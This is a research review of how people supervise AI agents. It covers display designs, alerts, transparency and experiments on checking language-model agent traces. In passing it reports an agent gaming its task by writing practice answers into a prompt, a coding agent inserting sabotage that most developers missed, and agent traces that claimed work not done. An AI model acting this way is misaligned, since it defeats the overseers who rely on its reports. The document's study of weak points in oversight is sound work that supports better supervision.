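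If 3 robots in a swarm of 200 wander off, a display that shows every robot would have three stray dots. An icon based on the share of robots in each state would change by only 1.5 per cent, which nobody would notice. The icon works well if the supervisor needs to know what the swarm as a whole is doing, but badly if the danger comes from a few robots' mistakes. Ines's agents have different jobs, so an average over them would hide the one she needs to find.

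### Touch and sound

A supervisor who is reading can still hear and feel, so designers have tried to convey some information through sound and touch instead of on the screen. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe experiments by Dixon and colleagues in which sound alerts improved performance only on the tasks they concerned, while automating a task also improved performance on unrelated ones. This makes sense if people know from a sound when to look but still have to do all the work that follows.

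In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, 18 people watched for hazards using three monitors, a vibrating vest, or both. In a car scenario, up to three vehicles approached from eight possible positions, and the position of a vibration on the wearer's back showed the direction of each approach. In a drone scenario, up to three drones approached from 14 positions at three heights. The vest showed direction in the same way, and a vibration on the chest meant that the drone was coming from above, while one on the stomach meant that it was coming from below. The table gives average scores on the awareness questionnaire SART (higher is better) and the workload questionnaire NASA-TLX (lower is better).

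| | Awareness, cars | Awareness, drones | Workload, cars | Workload, drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screens only | 21.3 | 16.0 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Vest only | 23.7 | 21.5 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Screens and vest | 25.5 | 21.5 | 4.8 | 5.8 |

Participants scored significantly higher on awareness with either display that included the vest than with the screens alone, and workload did not differ significantly between the displays. The gain in awareness looked larger for drones, where there was more to watch, but there were too few participants to confirm this. On the part of SART that covers understanding, only the combination of screens and vest was significantly better than the screens alone.

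After each trial, people also reported how many vehicles had approached, from where and in what order, but the analysis covers only the questionnaires. A tone announced every hazard, so the experiment did not test whether someone who was busy or bored would notice a hazard without one. The vest also picked out the approaching vehicles, while people using the screens had to find them among the others. Some of the vest's advantage may therefore come from this selection, and highlighting the same vehicles on the screens might have produced it too.

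*Embodied Supervision* (Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie, 2024) came closer to isolating the effect of touch. Ten people watched a cursor and three moving targets, and had to say which target the cursor was following. A hidden experimenter acted as the automation and steered the cursor with a joystick. In one condition, the participant's hand rested on a second joystick that moved with the experimenter's. In another, participants could see the second joystick moving but didn't touch it, and in the third it stayed still.

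The joystick sets the cursor's speed, so its movement gives an early clue to where the automation is heading. A push to the right is visible in the joystick before the cursor has gone far. Participants had also practised steering, so they knew what such a push meant.

Participants named the right target 88.3 per cent of the time when they felt the joystick move, 84.7 per cent when they only saw it move and 86.6 per cent when it stayed still. Only the difference between feeling and seeing, about three seconds in a 90-second trial, was statistically significant. The experimenter steered less accurately in the two conditions with a moving joystick, which may have lowered those scores. Several participants said they ignored the moving joystick or found it distracting when they could only see it.

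People felt or saw the same movement, so this is evidence that the choice between touch and sight matters when the eyes are already busy. It is harder to apply to Ines's agents, because a decision to skip a rehearsal doesn't have a direction and speed that a hand can follow from moment to moment, as a drone does.

Wang and colleagues also cite two reviews that pooled earlier experiments. One found that adding touch improved performance, most of all under high workload. The other found that touch worked better than a visual signal for telling drivers who were looking at something else to take over from a self-driving car. Both findings support using touch or sound to alert a busy person to a problem, but they provide much less evidence about using them to explain the problem.

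### Agents that give their reasons

Ines might catch the missing rehearsal if she knew why the agent had moved on without it. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory built a model around this idea in 2014, called situation awareness-based agent transparency. *Transparency* here means how well the display lets a person follow what an agent is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. The model has three levels, which match Endsley's three levels of awareness:

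- Level 1 covers the agent's goal, current status and planned actions. For the phone-number agent, this could be "tests finished, opening the pull request".
- Level 2 adds the reasoning, including the constraints the agent considered. It might say that the agent took the passing tests as sufficient and left out the trial on the copy.
- Level 3 adds forecasts and uncertainty, such as how many customer records the script will probably fail to convert.

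The levels describe what information a display should contain. A designer can present each level as text, an icon, a line on a map or a mixture of these.

Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested the model with 30 people who directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. As the display added the agent's reasons and then its forecasts and uncertainty, people performed better and trusted the agent more, while their workload and response times did not rise.

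Other tests used RoboLeader, a software agent that helps one person direct a team of robots. In an early experiment by Chen, Barnes and Qu (2010), people worked with four or eight robots. With RoboLeader they finished missions about 13 per cent faster, but they found no more targets than people without it. People found fewer targets and had poorer situation awareness with eight robots than with four. Later, Chen and Barnes deliberately lowered RoboLeader's reliability to 60 or 90 per cent. Whether it tended to raise false alarms or miss problems affected how well people did on tasks that required scanning the screen.

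In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) then ran two experiments, each comparing three levels of explanation from RoboLeader. Participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles through a screen with seven windows showing a map, two message panels and four camera views. RoboLeader recommended route changes, some of which were wrong. The researchers counted how often people accepted the wrong ones, which is a direct measure of overreliance.

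In the first experiment, participants had information only about their current route. Giving them RoboLeader's reasons made them less complacent and helped to prevent overreliance. But adding further information whose meaning was unclear made them complacent again, lowered their performance, and made their trust match RoboLeader's reliability less well.

In the second experiment, participants also had information about the alternative route. Access to RoboLeader's reasons had little effect, and differences between people seemed to matter more. The reasons probably mattered less because participants could now compare the two routes themselves. This suggests giving Ines the evidence she needs to judge the agent's choice, such as a list of the databases it used. Explanations may be most useful where she can't get that evidence.

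The experimenters scripted RoboLeader's messages, whereas a coding agent writes its own account. The RoboLeader results therefore show how reasons affect a supervisor when someone other than the agent has controlled their content.

### What the reviews of transparency found

Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft (2020) reviewed the theory of agent transparency and the few experiments that had tested it. The experiments suggested that transparency can improve operators' decisions, but the results for workload and speed were mixed. van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir later searched the literature systematically and found 17 controlled experiments, with an overall trend in favour of transparency. When people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised agents, transparency tended to improve their situation awareness and performance without adding to their workload.

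The benefits varied with the task, the type of agent and how closely the designers had worked the explanations into the main display. Performance can also improve without people catching more of the agent's mistakes, because the agent's reasons may help them understand the situation and choose better plans. The RoboLeader study is a better guide to overreliance than the other experiments in this section because it counted the agent's mistakes that people accepted.

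These experiments also make it hard to tell how much the form of the display mattered, because many displays mixed text with icons and maps, and each extra level of transparency gave people more information, more to read and often another place to look. If a designer adds a forecast as a dotted line on a map and a reason as a sentence in a message panel, and people then make better decisions, the cause could be the forecast, the reason, the dotted line or the combination. As with the plant displays, separating the effect of form from the effect of content would require comparing the same content in both forms.

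Time pressure could easily change the answer. An adult reading at average speed takes about five seconds to read a 20-word explanation. Bahodi and colleagues' robots could stop completely after six seconds, so anyone who read an explanation first would have had almost no time left to prevent the stop. Ines has minutes or hours before the migration script runs on live data, so she would have time to read one if something made her look at the phone-number agent.

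## Experiments on checking what language-model agents did

Suppose something does make Ines look at the phone-number agent an hour after it opened its pull request. The run is over, and she has to decide whether to accept the result. Three experiments by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues come closest to her situation. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm with some experience with agents. They used Magentic-UI, whose agent works mostly in a web browser.

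### Mistakes people missed in an ordinary trace

In the first study, each person ran three tasks at once. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant in an online cart, collect every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and calculate how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. People could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again. Excluding attempts that timed out or broke down, the person and the agent together got the pizza wrong in 1 of 9 attempts, the recipes in 5 of 10 and the aquarium in 10 of 12.

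In the failed pizza attempt, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The written trace listed all three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the agent's browser held only two. The participant could have found the mistake by counting the items in the live browser view, which showed the cart directly. The trace described the agent's actions, and someone still had to check their effects.

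The aquarium mistakes were harder to see, because a sum of money doesn't show the assumptions behind it. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six people noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Only two people noticed that, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching the browser at the right moment.

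Four people focused on the final result, and four others checked further only if something in it looked wrong. One participant saw that the agent was not using the official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." The study did not compare displays, so it shows what people miss with an ordinary trace but not whether a different display would help.

### A flowchart, cited text and a checklist

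In the second study, 12 people, eight of them from the first, judged runs that had already finished. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave them three ways of seeing what the agent had done:

- The flowchart had a box for each important action and arrows for their order. Clicking on a box opened a screenshot with the relevant part highlighted.
- The cited text was a short account of the answer and the reasons for it, with underlined phrases that opened screenshots.
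- The checklist, which the researchers call a specification, had a list of requirements for the answer, ticked if the agent had met them. Below it was a list of assumptions the agent had made, for example that a museum member would not bring guests.

The full Magentic-UI trace stayed on the screen in every case. Each person judged two wrong results and one right one with each design, answering "yes", "no" or "insufficient information". The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages, which fit 23 verdicts on wrong results, one fewer than planned.

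| | Flowchart | Cited text | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong results caught | 39% (9 of 23) | 52% (12 of 23) | 65% (15 of 23) |
| Right results judged correctly | 92% (11 of 12) | 83% (10 of 12) | 100% (12 of 12) |
| Average time on a wrong result | 427 seconds | 294 seconds | 542 seconds |
| Average time on a right result | 320 seconds | 574 seconds | 492 seconds |

The checklist looks much better than the flowchart, but the gap is only six verdicts, and each design was tested on different tasks. People used the flowchart to check a list of hikes in Yellowstone and a link to the dog genome, and the checklist to check two searches for gyms. Differences in task difficulty could have produced the same ranking. The researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct verdict for both wrong results shown with cited text, but for only one of the two shown with each of the other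 designs.

People also took longest with the checklist and went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four with the flowchart and two with the cited text. At these speeds and hit rates, someone checking an even mix of right and wrong results for an hour would catch about 1.9 wrong ones with the flowchart, 2.2 with the cited text and 2.3 with the checklist. The times include thinking aloud, so the exact figures mean little. Still, when time is fixed, the checklist's advantage is much smaller than it looks from the percentages.

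### Why the flowchart hid faulty steps

Although a flowchart is graphical, it directly shows only the order of the actions. A box for reading reviews looks the same whether the agent read them carefully or misread them. The leaking-tank display works because its rectangle leans when something is wrong, whereas a flowchart can look just as tidy after a bad run as after a good one.

It can reveal a missing step to someone who knows what to expect. The Yellowstone task asked for hikes that at least three people with children had recommended. One participant caught a mistake because the agent's process did not include reading the reviews to see whether the reviewers had children. If Ines had her four steps in mind, she might notice that a flowchart of the phone-number run had no box for the rehearsal. But the box for the test run wouldn't show her that the test customers' phone numbers were all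 neatly formatted.

Six of the 12 participants explained accepting a wrong result by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." They took the agent's plan matching the one they would have made as evidence that the agent had carried it out correctly. This is weak evidence because agents often have a sensible plan when they fail. Suppose that half of an agent's results are wrong, and that 95 per cent of its right results and 85 per cent of its wrong ones come with a sensible-looking plan. Seeing such a plan should then raise a supervisor's confidence in a result only from 50 to 53 per cent.

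Showing evidence had a similar effect. Four people justified accepting a wrong result on the grounds that there was support for it on the screen. Some of them believed they had checked thoroughly when they had missed something. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues concluded that summaries of the process reduce reading but give people a reason to rely too much on the agent.

### What persuades people when they can't check

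A second group of experiments tested descriptions of a process more directly, by giving people a model's answers with or without an account of how it had reached them. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high-school graduates to judge answers to science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were meant to be too difficult for the participants to solve, so they had to rely on the explanation. Half of the answers were wrong. The table shows four of the five groups, each of 25 people.

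| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity, d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60% | 54% | 0.16 |
| The model's reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 0.57 |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.54 |

The sensitivity figures are calculated from the published rates. Palod and colleagues concluded that reasoning traces persuade people without informing them, and that only the arguments for and against improved their judgement, but the rates do not support such a sharp contrast. People who saw the reasoning trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw nothing else, and no more wrong ones, so their sensitivity rose about as much as it did with the two-sided arguments. The difference was that people accepted answers more readily with the trace, where the criterion was 0.39,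 than with both sides, where it was 0.19 (higher values here mean readier acceptance). The two-sided version is the better choice for a supervisor whose worst mistake is accepting a bad result, because people accepted fewer wrong answers with it.

The clearest sign of persuasion is that people accepted more answers, right or wrong, when they found the reasoning trace helpful. When they found a trace helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer, they accepted 87 per cent of the answers and judged 56 per cent correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36 per cent and judged 67 per cent correctly.

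Keeping explanations short may not prevent people from relying too much on an AI. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports an experiment in which people had a relevant piece of information and were told that the AI lacked it. They followed the AI in 77.3 per cent of decisions when they saw no reasoning, 81.3 per cent when they saw a brief version and 81.7 per cent when they saw a long one. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers planted flaws in the model's reasoning. People who agreed with the model's answer tended to trust it more and notice fewer of the flaws.

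A graph can make faulty steps easier to find if it shows what each step produced. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested this with 125 undergraduates who checked solutions to school mathematics problems. One group read plain text, and another saw a graph with quantities as nodes and the calculations between them as connecting lines. For example, a reader could spot the mistake in a graph that gave the total length of ten 6-inch tiles as 50 inches. People with the graph judged 85.6 per cent of the solutions correctly, compared with 73.5 per cent for those with the text. Their accuracy in naming the faulty step was also higher, at 85.2 per cent compared with 66.1 per cent.

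The second comparison is stronger evidence because nine of every ten solutions contained a planted error, so someone who rejected everything without reading would have scored 90 per cent on the first measure and beaten both groups. Zhou and colleagues also tested two other interactive formats, one with the text split into highlighted steps and one that looked like program code. Neither was significantly worse than the graph. All three formats had colour coding, a summary of the problem and other features in common, so those features may account for much of the gain.

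### A checklist linked to the trace

For their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into the trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unclear and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement or assumption scrolled to the relevant text and screenshot. They compared this version with a close copy of the ordinary Magentic-UI trace.

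Twelve new people each judged four results, two right and two wrong, with each interface, with a soft limit of five minutes per result. The researchers balanced the order of the interfaces and which tasks went with each, which removes the main weakness of the second study. Effect sizes in the table are differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Confidence is on a scale from 1 to 7.

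| | Ordinary trace | Linked checklist | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per result | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time on wrong results they caught | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence in all verdicts | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong result | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

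The intervals are very wide. The accuracy data are compatible with the checklist doing moderate harm or helping a great deal. Only the interval for people's confidence in results they wrongly accepted excludes zero, and only barely. That comparison also rests on a small number of verdicts, some of them from the same people.

If the effect on confidence is real, it matters more than the few seconds saved. With the ordinary trace, people were much less confident when they accepted wrong results (3.64) than when they accepted right ones (5.05). With the checklist, they were about as confident in the wrong results they accepted (4.82) as in the right ones (4.71). Rechecking the results she felt least sure about would therefore help a supervisor like Ines find misses with the ordinary trace, but not with the checklist.

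The researchers suspect that the green ticks in the checklist misled people. The researchers had based the checklist on the agent's account of its work, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. People also tended to check whatever was easy to settle, such as arithmetic, and to miss mistakes elsewhere.

*PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that breaks a model's answers about research papers into claims and matches them with evidence. The 26 participants trusted the model significantly less when using this interface than when using an ordinary one, but how much they relied on the model did not change significantly.

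### How many wrong results people caught

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did not report hits and false alarms separately for the third study, so the counts below are inferred from their averages.

People gave 12 × 4 = 48 verdicts with each interface, half of them on wrong results. With the checklist, 37 verdicts (77.08 per cent) were correct, compared with 35 (72.92 per cent) with the ordinary trace. The published table has no entry for right results that people rejected with the checklist, so there were presumably none. In that case, people accepted all 24 right results with the checklist and caught 37 − 24 = 13 of the 24 wrong ones.

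With the ordinary trace, the people who rejected right results had an average confidence of 1.50 and a standard deviation of 0.71. Two ratings, a 1 and a 2, give exactly those figures. Two rejections leave 22 right results accepted and 35 − 22 = 13 wrong results caught. The average times provide a check, because the four kinds of verdict have to combine into the overall average:

*(13 × 270.79 + 11 × 251.85 + 2 × 151.31 + 22 × 208.39) / 48 = 232.87 seconds*

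This matches the published figure to the hundredth of a second. One rejection would have given 233.67 seconds and three would have given 232.08, so only two fits. The same calculation reproduces the averages for the checklist and the average confidence for both interfaces.

| | Ordinary trace | Linked checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results caught, out of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Right results rejected, out of 24 | 2 | 0 |
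| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.49 | 2.14 |
| Criterion, c | 0.64 | 0.97 |

The usual half-error correction makes the checklist's false-alarm rate 0.5/24 instead of zero. People with the checklist scored clearly higher at telling right results from wrong ones, but the whole difference comes from two verdicts and the correction. If one person using the checklist had rejected one right result, the checklist's sensitivity would have been 1.84. If two rejections fell at random among the 48 verdicts on right results, both would fall on the same interface 49 per cent of the time.

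People let 11 of the 24 wrong results through with either interface, after spending about four minutes on each. The checklist's four-point gain in accuracy came entirely from two right results that people rejected with the ordinary trace. The checklist may have helped them catch errors sooner, which would be useful to a busy supervisor, but they were also more confident when they missed one.

### Faster answers to set questions

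Newer studies of trace displays report larger gains, but most tested something easier than deciding whether a result is right. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, compared their interface with the standard dashboard for Hermes, an open-source agent. Eight people answered 14 or 15 questions about each of two runs, using a different interface for each. The questions covered the agent's overall activity, how it spent its time, the files it produced, its terminal commands and any problems in the run.

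People took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 seconds with the dashboard, and got 93 per cent of the answers right instead of 80 per cent. Both interfaces held the same five categories of information, so this is good evidence that layout alone can matter. The dashboard had a timestamp on each message, so readers had to subtract one time from another to find how long an activity took, much like the operator of the leaking tank. AgentGUI showed these durations in a chart, and people were 59 seconds faster with it on questions of this type. The *p*-value was 0.008, the lowest the researchers' test can give with eight people, so all eight were faster.

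Zhao and colleagues supplied the questions and told people where to look for the answers. In one run, an agent that was improving a prompt for answering medical questions broke its instructions by writing the answers to its practice questions into the final version. The prompt scored perfectly on the practice questions and 0.42 on the real test. The researchers measured how fast people could look up facts about such runs, but not whether people would have approved the runs.

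*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested VibeTrace, an interface that draws a coding agent's actions as a branching chain and colours failed ones red. Twenty people answered multiple-choice questions about ten extracts from real sessions, including questions about where an error was or what had caused it. With VibeTrace they got 95 of 100 answers right and took 44 seconds on average, compared with 76 right and an average of 100 seconds with the ordinary terminal log.

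This is the best of these results for graphical traces, but a step is coloured red only when a command or tool reports a failure. The phone-number agent's commands all succeeded, so its chain would have no red. Red can also mark failures that don't matter. In a separate trial, one user found three red steps in a long run. The first was a web search that had hit a usage limit, which didn't affect the outcome. The other two showed why the agent had never produced the report the user wanted.

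The result of the most lopsided comparison probably depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026), in *Graphectory Viewer*, asked five people to find runs with particular features, such as a command the agent had repeated at least 20 times. They found 21 of 25 with a graph that merges repeated actions, and 2 of 25 with a command-line viewer. Everyone used the command-line viewer first, and the researchers acknowledge that the tasks may favour visual search.

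A visualisation adds little when the text is easy enough to understand. In *ReTrace* (2025), people got 17 of 18 answers right using a model's raw reasoning trace, and 16 and 17 of 18 using two visualisations of it, so no display could have done much better than the text.

*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had 14 researchers review long research runs, either as a chat transcript or with a tree of the directions the agent had pursued, postponed or ruled out. Showing the abandoned directions could help with a complaint from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, that people could judge only the path the agent had taken. The participants said they understood the agent's decisions better with the tree and found the work less demanding. These are the participants' own ratings, though, and in the linked-checklist study people felt more confident without catching more errors.

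### One result at a time, with a browser to hand

None of these experiments tested whether a display helps more as the supervisor gets busier. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, people had three tasks running but only one kind of display. In the other two studies, they judged one finished result at a time. Theory predicts that a checklist should help someone with one minute per result more than someone with five. But a hurried person is also more likely to accept a green tick without checking the work behind it, so a heavier workload could increase the checklist's harm as well as its benefit.

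The researchers also wrote the summaries, ticks and highlights by hand in both the second and the third study. A real product would need a program to do this, and the program would make mistakes. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, built a program for part of the job. It picks out the web pages that an agent's answer depended on and reopens them with the same searches and filters, so that the user can check them directly. Zhang and colleagues went through 96 runs by hand and found that only 25 per cent of the steps mattered for checking the answer. The program found 86 per cent of the pages that mattered, and about 80 per cent of the pages it picked mattered.

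A supervisor who relied on such a program would therefore miss about one relevant page in seven, unless they went back to the full trace. In a test with 14 people, HANSEL reduced the time and effort of checking. But this comparison covered only tasks that people completed correctly, so it leaves out cases where they were fooled.

People in the third study could also use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think this may have reduced the difference between the two interfaces. Redoing a task also makes checking slow. In the second study, people estimated that doing a task themselves would take seven to eight minutes on average, then spent six and a half to nine minutes checking the agent's answer, though they were thinking aloud at the time. Several people in the third study said they would not put in that much effort in everyday life, especially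 for low-stakes tasks. People at work may therefore catch a smaller share of wrong results than these participants, who caught 13 of 24.

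## Experiments on supervising language-model agents while they work

A person who checks a finished run can accept the result, reject it or redo the work. A person who follows the run can also stop a mistake before it takes effect, which matters most for irreversible actions, such as sending an email. But they have to be watching the right agent at the right moment and realise that the moment matters.

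### People who saw the problem and let it pass

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people supervise agents operating live websites. They compared four arrangements that differed in how the person delegated the work and how closely they were engaged while the agent did it. Some were built around a plan. In a plan-based arrangement, Ines might agree on the four steps of the migration with the agent before it starts, instead of giving it a goal and dealing with whatever comes up. Closer engagement might mean confirming each action instead of stepping in only when something looks wrong.

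The researchers measured separately how often the agent did something problematic and how often people corrected it once it was visible. The supervision arrangement affected how often problems arose more reliably than how often people corrected them. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based arrangements, but people's success in stopping the remaining ones did not improve as much.

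Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent does something harmful in 40 of 100 runs without a plan and in 20 of 100 with one, and that people stop a quarter of these actions either way. Then 30 harmful actions get through without the plan and 15 with it, but the supervisors are no better at catching mistakes, so they are no safer when the agent does something harmful that the plan doesn't cover. The comparison may slightly understate how much plans help supervisors catch mistakes, because if a plan prevents the obvious problems, the remaining ones are harder to spot.

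Chen and colleagues also found that people who had the means to intervene still needed to recognise a risky moment as one that called for their judgement. In Endsley's terms, they could perceive the action without comprehending what it meant. If Ines had been watching the phone-number agent at 11:40, she would have seen it open the pull request and could have stopped it. But opening a pull request was on her list of steps, and nothing on the screen would have shown that this one was premature.

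Watching an agent closely can also narrow what a person sees. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested people on websites designed to steer visitors into choices against their own interests. Participants did some tasks themselves and watched a recorded video of an agent doing others, according to Northeastern University's *Dark patterns have long manipulated human behavior online*. Still, in 14 of the 16 tasks, they were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising the agent.

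Much of this gain came from caution. People often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, which probably stopped some good runs too. Supervisors also concentrated on the agent's path and noticed less of the rest of the page. The screen showed the agent's written plan beside its actions. Eight participants described switching between the two and often missing actions because the page changed so fast. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent made its choices.

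Some supervisors don't watch their agents work. The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made live monitoring optional and checking afterwards easier. Twelve of them worked for the same company, so the habit may partly reflect that company's practices.

### Keeping track of several coding agents

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers, mostly researchers and research interns, who estimated that they did 45 per cent of their coding with several sessions running at once. Many had started doing this to fill the time spent waiting for one agent to finish.

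Ten of the fourteen developers arranged their windows so that they could see every session at once, though some windows became too small to show fine detail. The other four gave each session a full screen and switched between them. With either layout, developers often missed updates when they turned away, even briefly. They usually stepped in because a session had finished, asked a question, hit an error or taken longer than expected. They most reliably missed the questions and errors, which needed the fastest response. Like the drones in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, some agents sat waiting because nobody had noticed that they needed help.

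One developer found long logs overwhelming and asked the agents for short summaries instead. Seven developers kept text files of decisions and results, which they reread when they came back to a session and gave to the next agent as background. One of them relied on these files and said, "I'm not looking at code."

Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot around these practices. Before the agents start, its planning screen maps the dependencies and file conflicts between tasks. While they work, a dashboard shows a card for each task, coloured blue for running, yellow for needing attention and green for completed. A yellow card blinks and shows the agent's question, and a button opens the agent's terminal. The dashboard also offers three levels of detail: a brief progress summary, a longer account of the session and the raw log. A small language model writes the summaries.

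Sixteen developers then worked on two small apps, one with ParallelPilot and one with GitHub Copilot alone, Microsoft's coding assistant. Each app had six tickets, or written change requests, and developers had 20 minutes per app. The researchers balanced the order of the tools and which app went with each.

| | Copilot alone | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets finished, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
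| Tickets finished per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| "I knew what each agent was working on" (1 to 7) | 4.00 | 5.06 |
| Feeling in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Throughput rose by 63 per cent. The differences in control and in redirecting agents were not statistically significant, and the difference in knowing what each agent was doing was borderline after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. With 16 people, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in control. Ratings for noticing when an agent needed attention rose by more than two and a half points, while those for redirecting an agent rose by about a fifth of a point. When asked which setup made output easier to verify, nine people saw no difference,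 four chose ParallelPilot and three chose Copilot alone.

The experiment tested ParallelPilot as a whole, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the dashboard. Some probably came from the planning screen, which warned people not to have two agents edit the same file at once. Of the eight people who used ParallelPilot first, six applied what they had learned when they later worked without it, mostly by asking about such conflicts.

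### Why throughput is not error detection

Neither condition required people to review code, manage pull requests or merge changes. The researchers checked that each ticket reported as finished matched a change in the code, but did not measure whether people caught the agents' mistakes. If Ines's migration had been one of the tickets, the script would have counted as finished without its rehearsal. A developer who sent the agent back to rehearse it would have finished fewer tickets per minute and scored worse.

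At 0.445 tickets a minute, developers using ParallelPilot had about 2.2 minutes per ticket for planning, answering questions and any checking, compared with 3.7 minutes without it. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, people who judged finished runs spent about four minutes on each and still accepted 11 of 24 wrong results. Those tasks may have been harder to check than a small ticket, but developers using ParallelPilot had very little time to check anything.

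*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of oversight. *Perceived oversight* is how carefully and successfully people think they have evaluated an agent's work. *Behavioural oversight* is what they visibly do, such as reading code, running tests or asking questions. *Effective oversight* is finding and dealing with a defect that the researchers planted. Its participants did six programming tasks with a coding agent while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Two tasks had no planted defect, two had a blatant one and two had a silent one. The ParallelPilot study measured output and perceived oversight, but it could not measure effective oversight because it included neither planted defects nor a review of the code.

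### Directing attention and judging work

An overview is good at directing supervisors to the agent that needs them because, whatever the task, a session is running, waiting, stuck or finished, and the software that runs it can usually detect which. Yellow can therefore mean the same thing every day, giving supervisors the familiar cue they need according to Rasmussen's theory.

Judging the work requires evidence specific to the task. To decide whether the migration is right, Ines needs to know what she asked for, what the script does and what data it has run on, which no fixed set of colours can show. Green on a ParallelPilot card means the agent claims to have finished, so the tool asks the developer to inspect and confirm the result.

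Better attention cues could even lead a supervisor away from the most serious mistake, because an agent that asks for help gets a blinking card while one that is wrongly confident gets a green card. At 11:40 the export-button agent has a small question and the phone-number agent has a bad result, so a dashboard working as designed would direct Ines to the export-button agent first. ParallelPilot's cues show when an agent has finished, hit an error, asked a question or become stuck. A run that skips a step may well finish early, and none of these cues would mark that as suspicious.

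Some participants noticed they were engaging less with the work. One felt a pull to keep going and was less likely to inspect the code closely. Others said that when they tracked sessions by hand, they had to work out again what the agent was doing at each switch, which kept the details fresh. Another admitted to "not thinking as hard" with ParallelPilot.

Long and colleagues recommend a short path from each status back to the code and decisions behind it. They also suggest choosing the level of detail for each task, since a change to a database's structure deserves a closer look than a syntax fix. By that rule, the display should show the evidence for Ines's migration by default. A link alone would not have helped her much, because she had no reason to click on it.

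Even a warning about an agent's work doesn't ensure that people check it. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94 per cent failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Explicit warnings from a monitoring program may have helped, but 56 per cent of the developers shown them still accepted the malicious code, and they reported not dwelling on the alerts.

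### Alerts that come too late or too often

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how alerts and workers' own vigilance combine. The experiment, run in August 2024, involved 647 customer-service workers on Taobao, a shopping site owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. The company randomly assigned 302 of them to supervise an AI agent that handled standard enquiries by chat while they dealt with other customers. The other 345 handled every chat themselves. Workers had about three chats open at once on average.

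Supervisors could watch the agent's chats and take over at any time. A monitoring program also transferred a chat to them when it detected a question beyond the agent's abilities or a frustrated customer. Wang and colleagues compared customers' ratings, on a five-point scale, with ratings of similar chats handled entirely by people.

| What happened in the agent's chat | Chats | Difference in rating |
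|---|---|---|
| Program flagged a question beyond the agent | 4,879 | Not significant |
| Program flagged a frustrated customer | 954 | −0.93 |
| Supervisor stepped in unprompted | 1,362 | −0.52 |
| Nobody stepped in | 3,874 | −0.86 |

Supervisors started only 19 per cent of the takeovers themselves and relied on the program for the rest. Its frustration alerts tended to come late in a chat, and when supervisors responded to them, they replied more slowly and wrote less than in other takeovers. Wang and colleagues conclude that people make more effort when they step in early, while a chat still seems recoverable.

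The timing evidence is only suggestive, because the company randomised who supervised but not when or why supervisors stepped in. Customers who became frustrated may have been harder to satisfy no matter when a person stepped in. Workers also had a financial reason to put their other customers first, because they could earn a quality bonus on those chats but were paid only by the number of chats for the type the agent handled.

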